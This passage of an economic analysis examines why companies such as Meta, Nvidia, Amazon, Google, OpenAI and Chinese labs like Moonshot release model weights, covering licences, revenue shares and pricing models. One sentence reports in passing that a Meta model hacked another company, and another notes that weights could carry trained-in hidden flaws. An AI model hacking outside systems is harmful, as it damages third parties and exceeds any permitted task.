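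The argument about lost revenue stopped being true in July 2026. Suppose Meta makes $100 million a year in profit by selling access to a model, and publishing the weights would cost it $60 million of that as customers moved to other hosts. Suppose also that release would bring Meta $40 million a year in other benefits. Those benefits would have justified release when Meta had no customers to lose, but now release would leave Meta $20 million a year worse off. If the hosts paid Meta $30 million a year for the right to sell the model, Meta would instead gain $10 million. A licence that charges large hosts therefore lets Meta keep some of the benefits of openness while it sells access.

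### The case of August 2026

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, says much less about Meta's interests. It mainly argues that AI more capable than people will be safest if everyone has it. Zuckerberg imagines that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases without deserving to. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would become fairer than they are today. He similarly expects defenders against hacking to gain more than attackers if capable models are widespread.

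The analogy holds only if people with the same model have the same power. But running a model takes computing power, so someone who can run 10,000 copies of the lawyer at once still has an advantage over someone who can run one. Zuckerberg himself argues that law enforcement and the military will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power. The analogy also most strongly supports releasing the best models, since they give their owners the greatest advantage, but Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed.

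Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) also reports Zuckerberg saying that the United States had to rethink its policies if its companies were to lead in open-weight models, where Chinese developers were ahead. He defended distillation, the training of a model on another model's output. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta has an obvious interest in that principle because it is trying to catch up.

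The essay never mentions advertising, as PPC Land noticed, although advertising pays for Meta's AI. It promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Meta therefore expects to sell the use of its models while publishing some of them. Its own services also give it data that a downloaded model does not. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta may by default use what people ask its personal agent, Muse. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open at home need not send Meta anything.

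Cheap models may also help Meta by hurting its rivals. When Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.1, Zuckerberg said that other laboratories' prices had "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidize its own prices with advertising revenue, while several competitors depend on what they charge for models. Meta still has this motive now that it sells access, as long as it earns less from its own sales than it gains from weaker rivals. But Meta could also put pressure on rivals' prices by selling a closed model cheaply, as it did that July.

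### Habibi's model of the decision to release

Habibi's theory accounts for both the lost revenue and the benefit of outside help. It starts with a company whose model is better than the best open one. The company owns some of the applications that can use the model, and outsiders own the rest. In each period, the company either releases the model permanently or keeps it closed for one more period and charges outsiders for a licence.

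If the model stays closed, outsiders can pay for it or use the weaker open model for free. They will pay no more than the difference in quality is worth to them, so the company's revenue depends on its lead. Only the company's own computing work improves the closed model, while outsiders who choose the open model improve that one and reduce the company's lead.

If the company releases its model, it loses the licence revenue, but everyone switches to the model and everyone's work improves it:

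*quality next period if closed = quality now + a × company's computing*

*quality next period if open = quality now + a × company's computing + b × outsiders' computing*

Here *a* and *b* measure how much each unit of computing improves the model, and Habibi sets both at 0.5 in his main calculation. Suppose the company's model has a quality of 110 and the best open model has 100. The company uses 4 units of computing and outsiders use 16. If the company keeps its model closed, the model's quality rises to 112. If outsiders meanwhile put 12 of their units into the open model, its quality rises to 106, and the company's lead falls from 10 to 6. If the company releases its model, the model's quality rises to 120, and all the company's applications earn more.

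The company compares the two streams of profit over all future periods, giving later profits less weight. If its lead is small, it can't charge much, so it releases the model. If its lead is above some threshold, licence revenue is worth more than outside help, so it keeps the model closed. Habibi also shows that a company that expects to keep its model closed will charge less than the price that would earn it the most today, because a higher price would drive customers to the open model, which they would then improve.

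Whether the company releases its model also depends on how many applications it owns. In a simplified example, there are 100 equally valuable applications. If the company releases the model, each outside application improves it enough to add $10,000 a year to the profit of every application. If the model stays closed, each outsider pays $200,000 a year for a licence.

| Applications the company owns | Gain from outsiders' improvements | Licence revenue lost | Net gain from release |
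|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9 million | $18 million | –$9 million |
| 60 | $24 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| 90 | $9 million | $2 million | $7 million |

The incentive to release a model rises with the company's share of applications, then falls when few outsiders are left to improve the model, a pattern Habibi calls an inverted U.

Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of possible uses of language models, so they have much to gain from outsiders. His evidence is patent applications for generating text, where Meta's covered 11% of the technical categories that appear in such applications, Google's 13% and IBM's 25%. Patents are an indirect measure, because a single product such as WhatsApp can put a model in front of billions of people without covering many categories.

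Since Meta cannot merge outsiders' fine-tuned weights into its next model, it has to benefit from their work in other ways, such as learning from published methods and data. MathCoder and WizardCoder, which outsiders built on Llama, came close to or slightly beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on tests of mathematics and coding. Meta could study the methods behind them, but so could its rivals. If Meta can use only a little of this work, *b* is small. In Habibi's calculations, a company with a small enough *b* keeps its model closed even when it has hardly any lead.

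### Habibi's evidence

Among 86 models with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Habibi found that those with a larger lead were less likely to have their weights released. A model's score made almost no difference to its chance of release once he took its lead into account. This supports the theory, but the link could also arise because developers spend more on improving models they already plan to sell.

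Large technology companies released more than other for-profit developers and were about as open as non-profit ones. But the sample includes only three large technology companies, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the result may reflect Meta's policy on Llama as much as any general effect of size.

Habibi also asked whether outsiders did more research after Meta released the first LLaMA. He followed about 6,400 people outside Meta who had contributed code to papers on language models, and compared them with about 4,800 contributors to popular software projects outside AI. He measured each person's weekly GitHub activity over 21 weeks against their average before the release.

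The researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then rose for several weeks. Relative to the comparison group, it increased by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. Changes to public code rose clearly among academics but not among industry researchers.

Interest in language models was growing quickly in early 2023 for other reasons, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi repeated the analysis using only the days before GPT-4 and found a smaller but still significant increase. However, he had no data on who used LLaMA, and the researchers' activity had already been rising somewhat faster than the comparison group's. Because that group consisted of programmers outside AI, the study cannot separate LLaMA's effect from that of anything else that excited AI researchers that spring. It also does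 not measure how much of the new research helped Meta.

### Why Meta closed and then reopened

The poor reception of Llama 4 best explains when Meta changed course. Meta reorganized its laboratories within months, and the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. But weak results alone are a poor reason to close a model, since few people will pay for a weak one. Muse Spark was worth selling because it was stronger. According to *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* in The Decoder, independent tests showed that it had narrowed the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

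The change also fits Habibi's theory, in which a company closes a model when its lead over open alternatives grows and releases it when the lead shrinks. In late July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which RedMonk judged comparable to closed models that had led the field shortly before. About two weeks later, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. By the time Meta released it, the model no longer had a clear lead. In Meta's own comparison, reported by Riley, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, but beat every listed rival on a test of using software tools. Kimi K3 cannot be the whole reason for the change, because Meta had already said in April that it hoped to open later versions.

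Habibi would also expect a company that wants to keep customers away from open rivals to set a low price, as Meta did in July, but a newcomer might charge little anyway. His theory explains the change in Meta's attitude since 2024 less well. Meta's share of the possible uses of language models probably did not change much in two years, so his inverted U cannot explain the change.

Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that Meta resumed open releases in response to businesses that wanted more control over their models as the cost of inference rose. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg said Meta could resume them because the new laboratory was now running. That may explain why open releases were delayed, but not why Meta started selling access during the delay.

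Safety is a less convincing reason for closing Muse Spark. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* reports that Zuckerberg suggested in July 2025 that Meta would be careful about what it opened. RedMonk repeats a description of Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing", which could refer to safety or to business. But *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta promised to publish a more recent version. It made the promise four months after the launch, and only days after one of its models had hacked another company. If Meta had closed its models mainly out of caution, it would have been more likely to wait.

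Safety did affect how Meta released the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people who download a model can run it without the protections built into Meta's services. The company also said the model met its thresholds for release. Zuckerberg said an independent board would approve the safety criteria and check whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

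The commercial and safety explanations for keeping Muse Wonder closed are hard to separate. Kitson reports that Wang cited security and performance, but a more capable model is both more dangerous to publish and more valuable to sell. If Muse Wonder meets Meta's own safety thresholds and Meta still keeps it closed, the reason is probably commercial.

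## Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI: open models from companies that sell something else

Once Meta began charging for its models, each open release put some of those sales at risk. Nvidia has few such sales to lose. It makes its money from the chips that models run on, so it gains whenever people use more computing power, whichever company trained the model. Amazon and Google gain similarly by renting out computers, but Google also sells access to its best models. OpenAI mainly sells access to models, so its reasons for giving one away are less obvious.

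### Nvidia's $26 billion

Nvidia's best-known open models are its Nemotron language models, which RedMonk counts among the rare exceptions to China's lead in large open-weight models. Nvidia also develops open models for robots, self-driving cars and drug discovery (Nvidia, 2026). A company that builds robots with one of these models will need chips to adapt it and more to run it.

The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. It cited a financial filing and executives' interviews with Wired. The figure may come from the $26.0 billion of multi-year agreements to rent computing from cloud companies that Nvidia had in late 2025. Nvidia's commentary for investors, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, said these agreements supported research and development and DGX Cloud, Nvidia's own computer rental service.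 By then, according to Techstrong IT, Nvidia was using DGX Cloud internally for everything from chip design to model development. Open models may therefore account for only part of the $26 billion.

In a later filing, Nvidia reported $29 billion of these agreements as of July 2026 and explicitly named open models, along with self-driving software, as work they supported. Payments peak at $8 billion in the financial year that starts in February 2027. The total isn't a budget for open models, because it includes the self-driving software and leaves out salaries and the computers Nvidia owns, but it suggests that Nvidia is spending billions of dollars a year.

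Nvidia can easily afford this. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. The $29 billion total is less than half of that quarter's profit, and the $8 billion for the most expensive year is about 11 days of profit at that rate. Nvidia may also recover some of the rent through chip sales. Techstrong IT describes an agreement in which Nvidia rents 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda, a cloud company.

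### How much extra demand would cover the cost

In an economic model by Leisten, giving an AI model away pays when complementary services are profitable enough. The release test gives a rough idea of how profitable they must be. Release pays if:

*extra spending on the complement × company's share of it × profit margin > cost of the model + profit on lost sales*

Nvidia sells chips, which are the complement to its open models, and it loses almost no model sales by releasing the models openly. The table shows how much these models would have to add to all chip makers' combined sales for Nvidia to break even, assuming the models cost it $8 billion a year. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is about 75%.

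| Nvidia's share of the extra sales | Extra sales needed at a 75% margin | Extra sales needed at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $13 billion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $21 billion | $64 billion |
| 25% | $43 billion | $128 billion |

At its current margin, Nvidia's own sales would have to rise by $10.7 billion, or 2.3% of the $463 billion it would earn in a year at the October quarter's rate.

Open models add to Nvidia's sales only if they create new demand for its chips. Someone who switches to Nemotron from another model that already runs on Nvidia's chips may add nothing. A more efficient model could even reduce the number of chips people need. Investors seem to have feared this in January 2025, when Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap, capable models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases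 of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that the use of both open and closed models grew afterwards, and that demand for computing did not fall. This is evidence against the investors' fear, but demand for AI was growing for many other reasons, so we can't tell from it how much open models added.

### What other chip makers would gain

Other chip makers can benefit from Nvidia's models without paying for them. According to RedMonk, 19 of the models use the permissive OpenMDW licence, which lets people run them on any hardware. Nvidia warned investors in its filing for the quarter to April 2026 that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if people deployed it on competitors' platforms.

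Google dealt with a similar problem on Android by withholding the Play Store from manufacturers that did not accept its terms. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it has promised not to impose such conditions there. Huang (2026) said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that users would not need Nvidia's chips and that the site would keep supporting other companies' hardware. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million a year. Nvidia must therefore expect a return from another source, most plausibly chip sales.

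The Decoder describes Nvidia's open models as a way to keep developers tied to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia can do this by making sure each new model runs well on its own chips from the first day, without restricting anyone. Other chip makers then have to do the same work for their own chips.

Nvidia's share of the gain is probably smallest in China. Its revenue from customers based there fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $4.6 billion a year later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* warns that the business of running models could become more competitive if Chinese chip makers achieved enough scale and performance. Open models would then increase demand for chips that compete with Nvidia's.

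### Whether Nvidia wants to weaken the closed laboratories

Gee (2026), in the investment newsletter *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, argues that Nvidia releases open models to protect itself from its customers. If a few closed laboratories earned most of the money in AI, they could press Nvidia for lower prices or pay for chips of their own. Free models would reduce the laboratories' profits and spread demand across more buyers. Gee overstates the case by adding that every dollar a closed laboratory earns from its position is a dollar not spent on Nvidia's chips, since the laboratories spend much of their revenue on computing.

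Nvidia's other commitments also suggest that it is not trying to weaken the laboratories. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres that OpenAI will use in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia will pay only if OpenAI defaults, but it would be unlikely to take on that risk if it were trying to weaken OpenAI.

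Nvidia has also defended open models that it did not make. In July 2026, when the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Nvidia seems to be acting more like a seller of complements, which benefits from having as many model suppliers as possible, both open and closed. A company that only wanted its own models to succeed would have welcomed a ban.

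### Google and OpenAI: giving away the smaller model

Google keeps its Gemini models closed and releases the weights of the smaller Gemma family. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 while selling access to stronger models. Economists call this versioning, which means offering products of different quality so that customers who value quality most still pay for it. Many software companies do the same with a free basic edition and a paid professional one.

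The free version limits what the company can charge for the paid one. Suppose 1,000 businesses each value a closed model at $1,000 a year, and the best free model is worth $200 to them. They will pay up to $800 for the closed model, because at any higher price they would be better off with the free one. If the company releases a model worth $500, it can charge only $500 for the closed one, and its revenue falls from $800,000 to $500,000. If the release brings in $100,000 of other benefits, the company is still $200,000 worse off. Releasing a model worth $200 would cost it no revenue, because its customers already have a free model that good.

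The result changes if a rival releases the $500 model first. The company's price then falls to $500 whatever it does, so it can publish an equally good model without losing any more revenue. A company that sells access should therefore be willing to match the best open model, or slightly exceed it, but not to publish anything close to its own best. This fits Habibi's finding that developers were less likely to release models that were well ahead of the best open one, and the timing of gpt-oss, which came out several months after DeepSeek's models.

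*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists the revenue that closed developers could lose: per-token fees, subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus, and charges for fine-tuning. A free model most directly threatens the fees for tokens and fine-tuning, because businesses can run and adapt it themselves. ChatGPT subscribers pay for a finished service and are less likely to switch to running a model themselves.

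Businesses are also slower to switch than the example assumes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that users still pay several times as much for closed models as for open ones, and that some need a supplier they can hold responsible. A company can therefore release a somewhat better model than the example suggests without losing many customers.

The companies can also release a free model suited to different uses from the paid one. RedMonk notes that Gemma and gpt-oss, like most American open models, are small enough to run on local hardware. They can work without an internet connection or on data that a customer will not send to anyone else, so some of their users would never have paid for a cloud service. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) points out that models below the cutting edge may be useful only for a limited range of applications.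 That limits their value to the public but also protects the developer's sales.

Google's costs are also low because it distills Gemma from Gemini, so it has already paid for much of the work. Its return is harder to identify, since someone who runs Gemma on a laptop rents no computers from Google. The most likely benefits are easier recruitment and future cloud customers, both of which Rock suggested for TensorFlow. OpenAI has no comparable cloud business, so it probably gains mainly by keeping developers who want open weights from getting used to a competitor's models.

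Companies may release small models for reasons other than versioning. Small models are cheaper to train, and a company worried about misuse would also hold back its most capable model. A company concerned only about training costs would release a small model that was nearly as good as its paid one, but a company protecting its sales would keep it closed.

### IBM: selling access to the model it gives away

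*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that IBM releases Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence and also charges customers by usage to run some of them on its watsonx.ai service. The paper treats access to the weights and freedom under the licence as separate choices, and argues that a developer with its own paid services has reason to consider how each choice affects demand for those services.

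IBM can offer Granite on generous terms, even though any host can sell the model for less, because it earns much of its return from consulting and other software. RedMonk argues that a client using Granite is more closely tied to IBM than one using another company's model. Alibaba, which also has a cloud business, publishes some models for similar reasons.

### Amazon's Ergo and Garman's remark

Matt Garman, Amazon's cloud chief, told analysts in 2025 that open models were expensive to develop and that many had no obvious business model to sustain them. He gave these as reasons for not giving away a model that had cost billions.

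A cloud company like Amazon can earn money by hosting models that others paid to train, just as AWS earned money by hosting Elasticsearch and Redis. RedMonk observed that Amazon had been less aggressive than Google and Alibaba in developing its own models.

By December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was the best open-weight model from any American company. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about six months behind the best closed models available to the public.

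Garman's remark and Ergo may be compatible, because Ergo may have cost much less than the billions he had in mind, or Amazon may have found a return that he did not see in 2025. One possible return is having a model to host that no other developer can restrict. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta all put commercial restrictions on their largest open models in 2026, and Meta's apply specifically to large hosts. Amazon had earlier responded to Elastic's restrictions on hosting by developing OpenSearch.

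### How close to the frontier these companies will go

Companies that sell access to their best models have good reason to match their rivals' open models, but little reason to surpass them. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, Google and OpenAI could keep customers by improving their closed models and would have much less pressure to improve their open ones, which would probably fall further behind the closed models.

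Nvidia and Amazon could go further with open releases than Google and OpenAI because they depend less on selling access to models. Ergo's six-month lag is the best evidence so far of what companies that sell complements will pay for. Nvidia has the money to narrow that lag, but a free model as good as OpenAI's would hurt OpenAI, a customer whose leases Nvidia has guaranteed. A model some months behind still creates demand for chips among businesses that could not afford the best closed models, and it does less harm to the laboratories that sell them.

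Nvidia's support also depends on its profit margin. If other companies' chips became interchangeable with its own, competition would reduce both its margin and its share of any new demand. If Nvidia earned a 25% margin and made half of the extra sales, open models would have to add $64 billion a year to total chip sales to cover the same $8 billion cost. VA Linux was in much the same position with its servers.

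## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot: open models from Chinese laboratories

Nvidia can earn back the cost of a free model by selling chips, and Amazon by renting out computers. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell little besides access to their models. The release test therefore suggests they should keep their best models closed, but they publish their weights. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and MiniMax, have often done the same.

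These companies fund their models in different ways. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early models with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. Moonshot, which the AI researcher Yang Zhilin started the same year, depends on investors and on the fees it charges for its Kimi models. MiniMax also runs consumer apps. Of the four, only Alibaba, the online retailer that develops the Qwen models, has an obvious complement to sell, because it runs a large cloud business.

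### Attracting researchers and investors

Liang explained his reasons to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, before DeepSeek was well known abroad. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source more cultural than commercial, and thought it helped attract people.

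Using openness to recruit researchers is the corporate form of career signalling, but it explains DeepSeek's papers better than its release of model weights. DeepSeek's technical reports list contributors by name, so its researchers can show publicly what they have worked on. They would get that credit even if the weights stayed secret. Releasing the weights mainly lets outsiders confirm that the model is as good as the report says, and they could do much of that by paying for access to a closed model.

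Moonshot's history is better evidence that publishing weights matters. According to the newsletter Interconnected, the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot published the weights of the later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found that its open models were good at coding and cheap. Kimi K3 put the company on the front page of the New York Times in July 2026.

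Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a measure of expected sales, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, before K3 came out, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Investors valued the company at $31.5 billion in a funding round that summer. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports that its value had reached about $50 billion by October. The increase of $18.5 billion is more than 60 times the June revenue. A company that can raise money on such terms may care more about impressing investors than about this year's sales.

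But the later Kimi models were also better than the first, and investors were paying high prices for AI companies generally. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) puts the valuation of DeepSeek at about $74 billion and that of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, at $66 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more with closed models. Free weights probably help most when a company is unknown and needs people to try its work. Moonshot needs that help less now, and has given K3 a stricter licence than its earlier models.

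### Customers who distrust a Chinese service

Some foreign companies will not send confidential data to a service in China, but with open weights they can run the model themselves or pay an American host to run it. Amazon's cloud business does not pass customers' questions or the model's answers to the developer, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In February 2026 Amazon added DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, a MiniMax model and a Qwen model to Bedrock, its service for hosted models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). A customer still has to trust that the developer did not train biases or hidden flaws into the weights.

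Distrust explains why a Chinese laboratory would want American companies to host its model, but not why it would give them the model for free. Anthropic keeps its weights closed and still sells its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Moonshot could have offered K2.5 on similar terms, but a large American company might not have bothered to negotiate with a Chinese start-up it barely knew. Free weights let Amazon try the model without a contract. Moonshot gained bargaining power once customers were asking for Kimi by name.

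### Using other companies' chips

The United States bans exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese laboratories often have more customers than they can serve, while companies that host their models abroad have their own chips. On 19 July 2026, three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to a headline from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

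Suppose Moonshot has enough chips to serve $10 million of usage a month, while customers want $30 million at its current price. If K3 stays closed, customers take the other $20 million elsewhere. If Moonshot publishes the weights, outside hosts can serve those customers while Moonshot's own chips stay fully used. The cost of lost sales in the release test therefore seems to be zero.

The revenue Moonshot gives up by releasing the model is not quite zero, because a closed seller with three times as many customers as it can serve could raise its price. If customers would pay 50% more for the limited supply, Moonshot gives up $5 million a month by letting hosts meet the demand. It would then do better to keep the model closed, unless the release brought other benefits worth at least that much. But if hosts paid Moonshot 30% of their $20 million, it would receive $6 million, which is $1 million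 more than it gave up. A shortage of chips is therefore a stronger reason to license a model to hosts than to give it to them.

This reason also weakens as chips become easier to get. Huawei has announced that its Ascend chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Open weights speed up this work, since any chip maker can download a model and adapt its software to it. But a laboratory with plenty of chips would see foreign hosts as competitors.

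### State support

China's government encourages open releases. Its national AI plan of August 2025 urged universities to count open-source contributions towards student credits and staff assessments. State-owned companies also invest in the laboratories. China Mobile joined private companies in investing more than $2 billion in Moonshot in May 2026, and funds owned by Chinese cities had invested in Z.ai the year before.

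A laboratory could receive most of this help without publishing anything. An investment from China Mobile, for example, can fund a closed model as easily as an open one. State support therefore helps explain how Chinese laboratories afford training, but it is a weaker explanation for why they release their models openly. It may matter more as a sign of official approval, because a founder who knows that the government wants Chinese technology to spread abroad has less reason to fear trouble over a release.

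The authorities have also complicated Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong. China Money Network reports that the company had to move its legal home from an offshore company to China before it could apply. Kitson reports that government agencies have opened data-security investigations involving both Moonshot and DeepSeek, which could delay the sale.

### Alibaba's cloud sales

Alibaba most resembles the server companies that funded Linux's development. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it needs customers for that infrastructure. A programmer who learns to use a free Qwen model on a laptop may later rent computers from Alibaba to run a bigger one.

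Alibaba has placed the fewest restrictions on models that people can run themselves. In April 2025 it released the Qwen3 family, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That September it launched a larger model, Qwen3-Max, but did not release its weights. In 2026 it released the weights of a large new model but sought a share of revenue from the companies that used it most, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026).

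Google divides its models similarly, between Gemma and Gemini. Alibaba has another reason to treat large models differently. It can't tell who is running a small model on a laptop, so it would find a fee nearly impossible to collect. But a very large model needs a data centre, and the hosts that sell access to it advertise publicly. Restrictions are therefore easiest to enforce on the largest models, which also bring hosts the most revenue.

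Alibaba also gains when Moonshot does well. By March 2024 it had bought about 36% of the company, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that stake. Alibaba now hosts K3, so it is Moonshot's shareholder, distributor and competitor.

### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot started selling access to K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. It had released Kimi K2 a year earlier under the permissive MIT licence, adding only the condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3's licence keeps that condition and adds another for hosts.

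The new condition applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which Moonshot AI defines as those that let customers run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliated companies together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The table applies the rule to hypothetical users.

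| User | Needs an agreement? |
|---|---|
| A large bank that runs K3 for its own staff | No |
| A software company that builds K3 into a tool for checking contracts | No |
| A website that passes requests to a copy of K3 hosted by someone else | No |
| A start-up host with $5 million in annual revenue | No |
| A small hosting service owned by a large retailer | Yes |
| A major cloud company that sells access to K3 | Yes |

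The retailer's hosting service needs an agreement because the threshold covers the whole group's revenue, including what it earns from groceries. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. A host can't avoid the rule by fine-tuning K3 first, because the licence also covers derivative works.

MongoDB tried to make hosts either publish their own code or negotiate, while Moonshot requires them to negotiate. Moonshot's legal position may be weaker than MongoDB's, because no court has decided whether copyright protects model weights. But a host that ignored the licence would still risk a lawsuit and might lose early access to the next Kimi model.

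The contract also creates a political risk. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that American courts might not let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A signed agreement with Moonshot is more clearly a business transaction. The Commerce Department could try to block it as a security risk, and sanctions on Moonshot would make it illegal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Moonshot's new income therefore depends partly on the US government's permission, which American hosts of K2.5 probably did not need.

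### What a 30% share would bring

In August 2026 Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from services related to K3. The companies had not agreed on the split, access to data, or how to audit the number of tokens. Without an audit, Moonshot would have to trust each host's figures, because it can't see how much a host runs on the host's own machines.

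Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies, and the Chinese company Chinasoft announced one in July. By 30 July, Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 through Fireworks, an independent host, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Amazon Bedrock's own catalogue still had only the previous generation of Kimi models in mid-August, according to *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026). Amazon added K3 in September under a revenue-sharing agreement, according to Yicai's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026). Alibaba's cloud has a similar arrangement, and Moonshot was still pursuing deals with other foreign clouds. The reports do not give Amazon's or Alibaba's percentages.

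The return depends on volume. Moonshot's list prices for K3 are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose that a host processes 1 trillion input tokens and 200 billion output tokens a month:

*input revenue = 1,000,000 million tokens × $3 = $3 million*

*output revenue = 200,000 million tokens × $15 = $3 million*

*Moonshot's share = 30% × $6 million = $1.8 million a month*

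That is $21.6 million a year, and Moonshot does not have to buy or run any chips. To match its June recurring revenue of $300 million, Moonshot would need about 14 times this volume, or $1 billion a year in hosted sales.

Discounts would reduce Moonshot's share. The host DeepInfra charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has recently processed and stored, and such input is common when a model works through a long task. If 80% of the input in the example qualified for this discount, the host's revenue would fall to $3.84 million a month and Moonshot's share to about $1.15 million.

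Moonshot has also lowered its prices. It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October at $2 and $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, the original volume without discounts would bring Moonshot $1.2 million a month. Moonshot again sold access first, then published the weights in early November. A head start of less than two weeks is too short to earn back much of the training cost, but it gives hosts time to prepare.

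Moonshot's accounts would show how these sums compare with its costs, but the company filed for its IPO confidentially, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, offers a rough guide. Its prospectus reported revenue of $53.4 million and research and development costs of $180.3 million for the first nine months of 2025. Moonshot has much higher revenue but also trains larger models.

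### Why hosts charge almost as much as Moonshot

On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven companies selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a site that connects customers to hosts. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 and $15. DeepInfra charged $2.85 and $14.25, only 5% less.

This is surprising because hosts pay nothing for training, so competition among seven of them should push the price close to the cost of running the model, as it did for servers that ran Linux.

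A fee to Moonshot would explain part of the gap. If a host spends $1.50 on chips and electricity to provide usage that it sells for $3, competition would push the price towards $1.50 if there were no fee. If the host owed Moonshot 30% of its revenue, it would have to charge about $2.14 to break even, because 70% of $2.14 is $1.50. For competition to stop at $3 with that fee, running the model would have to cost about $2.10.

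If serving the model does cost $2.10, Moonshot earns 90 cents whether it or a host serves the customer. Moonshot then has no reason to mind losing customers to hosts, whereas MongoDB and Redis did.

K3 probably costs less than $2.10 to run. K3.1 Pro has the same total number of weights, and Moonshot sells the same amount of usage of that model for $2. Unless Moonshot made the newer model much cheaper to run or sells it at a loss, K3 also costs less than $2 to run. Hosts may not have cut their prices because they had too few chips to take on more customers, so a cut would only have lost them money. Some may have copied Moonshot's price on the first day, or their agreements may limit discounts, as may also have happened with Meta's Muse Spark Open.

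Customers will pay such a fee only while K3 is better than the models hosts can offer without a fee. If DeepSeek released an equally good model under the MIT licence, hosts could sell it for $1.50 in this example, and Moonshot would have to accept a smaller share or lose the business. Moonshot can protect itself mainly by continuing to improve Kimi, which means paying for more training.

### MiniMax's stricter terms

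The Chinese laboratories have moved in different directions on licensing.

| Model | Terms for commercial use |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | Free for everyone |
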